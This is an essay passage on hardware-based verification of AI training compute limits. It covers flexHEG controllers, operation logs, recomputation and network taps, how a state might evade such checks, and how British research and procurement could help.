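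British work on secure processors could help with the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest basing it on an open design such as OpenTitan, which is due to gain CHERI. But Petrie and Aarne would ideally have it recheck the work of one of the 192 arithmetic cores on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would need a much faster processor than OpenTitan's. In a talk in *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) cited DARPA's HACMS project as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs.

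### A claim about 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a state declares a site with 10,000 accelerators, each with a flexHEG-style controller in its own enclosure. The state claims that, over 90 days, none of the accelerators took part in a training job of more than 10²⁵ operations. If each accelerator averages 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site can do about 3.9 × 10²⁵ in that time and could pass the limit in about 23 days. The state could train one model for the whole 90 days and report the work as four unrelated jobs of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations each.

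The fifth condition, that the report covers the activity in question, determines what the controllers must record. A total for each accelerator is not enough, because four separate jobs and one long job produce the same totals. Petrie and Aarne propose that each controller log how many operations every contributing accelerator has performed, and attach the log to any data it sends. The receiving controller merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each accelerator.

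Recording a separate figure for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the log kept only a running total, B's total of 3,000 would already include A's 2,000, and A would count those operations again and get 5,000. Separate entries avoid this by listing 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. At about 28 bytes per entry, a log covering all 10,000 accelerators would take only 280 kilobytes.

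The state could still save a model to disk, restart the accelerators and reload it as if it were new data. The controllers would therefore record a hash of all data from outside. The state would have to let an auditor examine the data or prove that it had already existed for a set period. If that period were three months, the four-part training run would take about a year instead of 90 days.

ARIA commissioned this method, but none of the projects it has listed under Safeguarded AI or Scaling Trust appears to be building it. The method also covers only accelerators that have a controller, so it provides no information about a second site that the state has not declared.

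British research can do more to ensure that the design is sound, at least for the controller's processor. CHERIoT-Ibex has an extensive proof that its circuits follow their specification, but the proof does not cover the circuits that would count operations or handle network traffic of up to 100 gigabytes a second. If the count comes from the accelerator itself, the inspector must also trust the accelerator's design or compare the count with something harder to falsify, such as power use.

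Open designs are the main British contribution to checking that chips are manufactured as designed, because inspectors can compare sample chips with them. ARIA's small projects on physical fingerprints might one day help to detect substituted chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting each device with three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result, so that one dishonest factory could not falsify a report. No British programme is known to be doing this for AI chips.

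Sound firmware is where British work helps most. CHERIoT could keep the log and the signing key out of reach of the code that handles messages, as in the earlier example of a signing controller. The rule for merging logs is also short enough to specify and prove:

new count = max(old count, received count)

A team funded by Safeguarded AI could prove that the compiled firmware always follows this rule and that no message can lower a count. Specifying how the controller should recognise a training operation would be harder.

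British work helps least with protecting the keys, since CHERI does not address physical attacks and ARIA has not funded a tamper-resistant computer. Random inspections could make up for this only if cheating required altering many devices. To hide 10²⁵ operations in 90 days by falsifying counts, the state would have to alter about 2,570 controllers. An inspector who examined ten controllers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered.

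A single altered controller would be enough to join the four jobs together. It could receive the weights of a finished model (the numbers that training produces) and send them on with a false log that shows almost no previous work. The unaltered controllers would accept the log because its signature was genuine. An inspector who examined 300 of the 10,000 devices would have a 3% chance of finding the altered one. Petrie and Aarne recognise a related danger, that someone who compromises one device could forge messages from others that had shared keys with it. Enclosures that only show signs of tampering would therefore be too weak for this claim unless the inspector had another way to check where each job began.

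### Network taps and recomputation

Recomputation is such a check. The state gives the inspector its training code, data and saved copies of the model from different points in each job. The inspector picks segments at random and repeats them on trusted accelerators to see whether they give the same results. If the rules also required each job to start from random weights that the inspector helped generate, the inspector could repeat the beginning of all four declared jobs. Three would fail the check because they began with a partly trained model.

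This takes relatively little hardware. Ten trusted accelerators, working at the same rate as those on the site, could repeat 0.1% of the quarter's work. If a tenth of the declared segments were false, checking 30 at random would give a 96% chance of catching at least one.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) summarises the difficulties. Accelerators do not always produce identical results, so the inspector must accept small differences, which a cheat might exploit. The state could also disguise earlier work as training data or hide malicious code in the job. The method does not work with online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data as people use it. The paper is a student's review of other research, supervised by Aarne, so it is a useful catalogue but not an independent judgement on flexHEGs.

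Recomputation tests only the work that the state declares. The state could claim that half its accelerators were idle while using them for a secret job. A network tap, a device that copies traffic between accelerators, could reveal that they were busy. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, and both sides could examine the devices first. But 10,000 accelerators, each sending 100 gigabytes a second, could together send a petabyte a second. Even if the taps kept only one second in a million, they might collect almost eight petabytes in 90 days. Encryption would also hide the contents unless the state supplied the keys.

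These methods avoid trusting the accelerators, but they still depend on chips in the taps and in the inspector's cluster. These chips are fewer and can be simpler than the accelerators, and both sides can help to choose and guard them. CHERI would be easier to introduce in these chips than in a commercial GPU. Its memory safety would be useful in a tap, which must process traffic from a party that may want to attack it.

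The main reasons to build security into accelerators are secrecy and scale. Recomputation requires a state to hand over its models and training data, at least to a cluster that both sides guard, and some states will refuse. A guarantee processor could confirm the limit continuously at thousands of sites, without the models leaving them. It would also help companies protect their models from theft. Ammann and Dalrymple make a similar commercial argument in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* and call for a publicly backed research programme modelled on DARPA's.

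Recomputation and taps are the better place to start, because they don't require persuading Nvidia to redesign its chips or waiting years for old ones to go out of use. Petrie and colleagues accept that inspections and other familiar methods could often be ready sooner, and that flexHEGs might be unnecessary if states trusted each other enough. Work on CHERI controllers would still be useful, since the same processor could be used in a tap now and in a guarantee processor later.

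### Britain's purchases and its research on cheaper AI hardware

The British government could encourage verifiable chips by asking for them when it spends money on AI hardware. Its £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, announced in June 2026, supports British chip companies, trains people to work in the industry and includes £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030 (Stan, 2026, *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*). None of these is a security or verification requirement, though individual contracts may contain one. The government also commits to buying AI chips from companies before their products are ready, but it is unclear whether these commitments include such a requirement.

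An advance purchase would be a good time to set a security requirement, because the company could still change its design. Petrie and colleagues recommend requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips that governments buy for high-security uses. Britain could also require memory-safe firmware on the control cores, which would give CHERI some of the demand it lacks. However, a small British chip company might struggle to meet several new security requirements while competing with Nvidia on speed and price.

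ARIA's Scaling Compute programme prioritises cost, aiming to make AI hardware more than 1,000 times cheaper. ARIA's *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) announces nearly £50 million for 12 teams and mentions no security or verification requirement.

If the programme succeeded, it could make an agreement harder to enforce. A cluster that costs £250 million today would cost £250,000, so many more organisations could afford one, and a state could hide one more easily. The new hardware might also use unfamiliar circuits, and engineers would need to develop new counters to track their operations. This would be easier to do while designing the hardware than after the chips had gone on sale.
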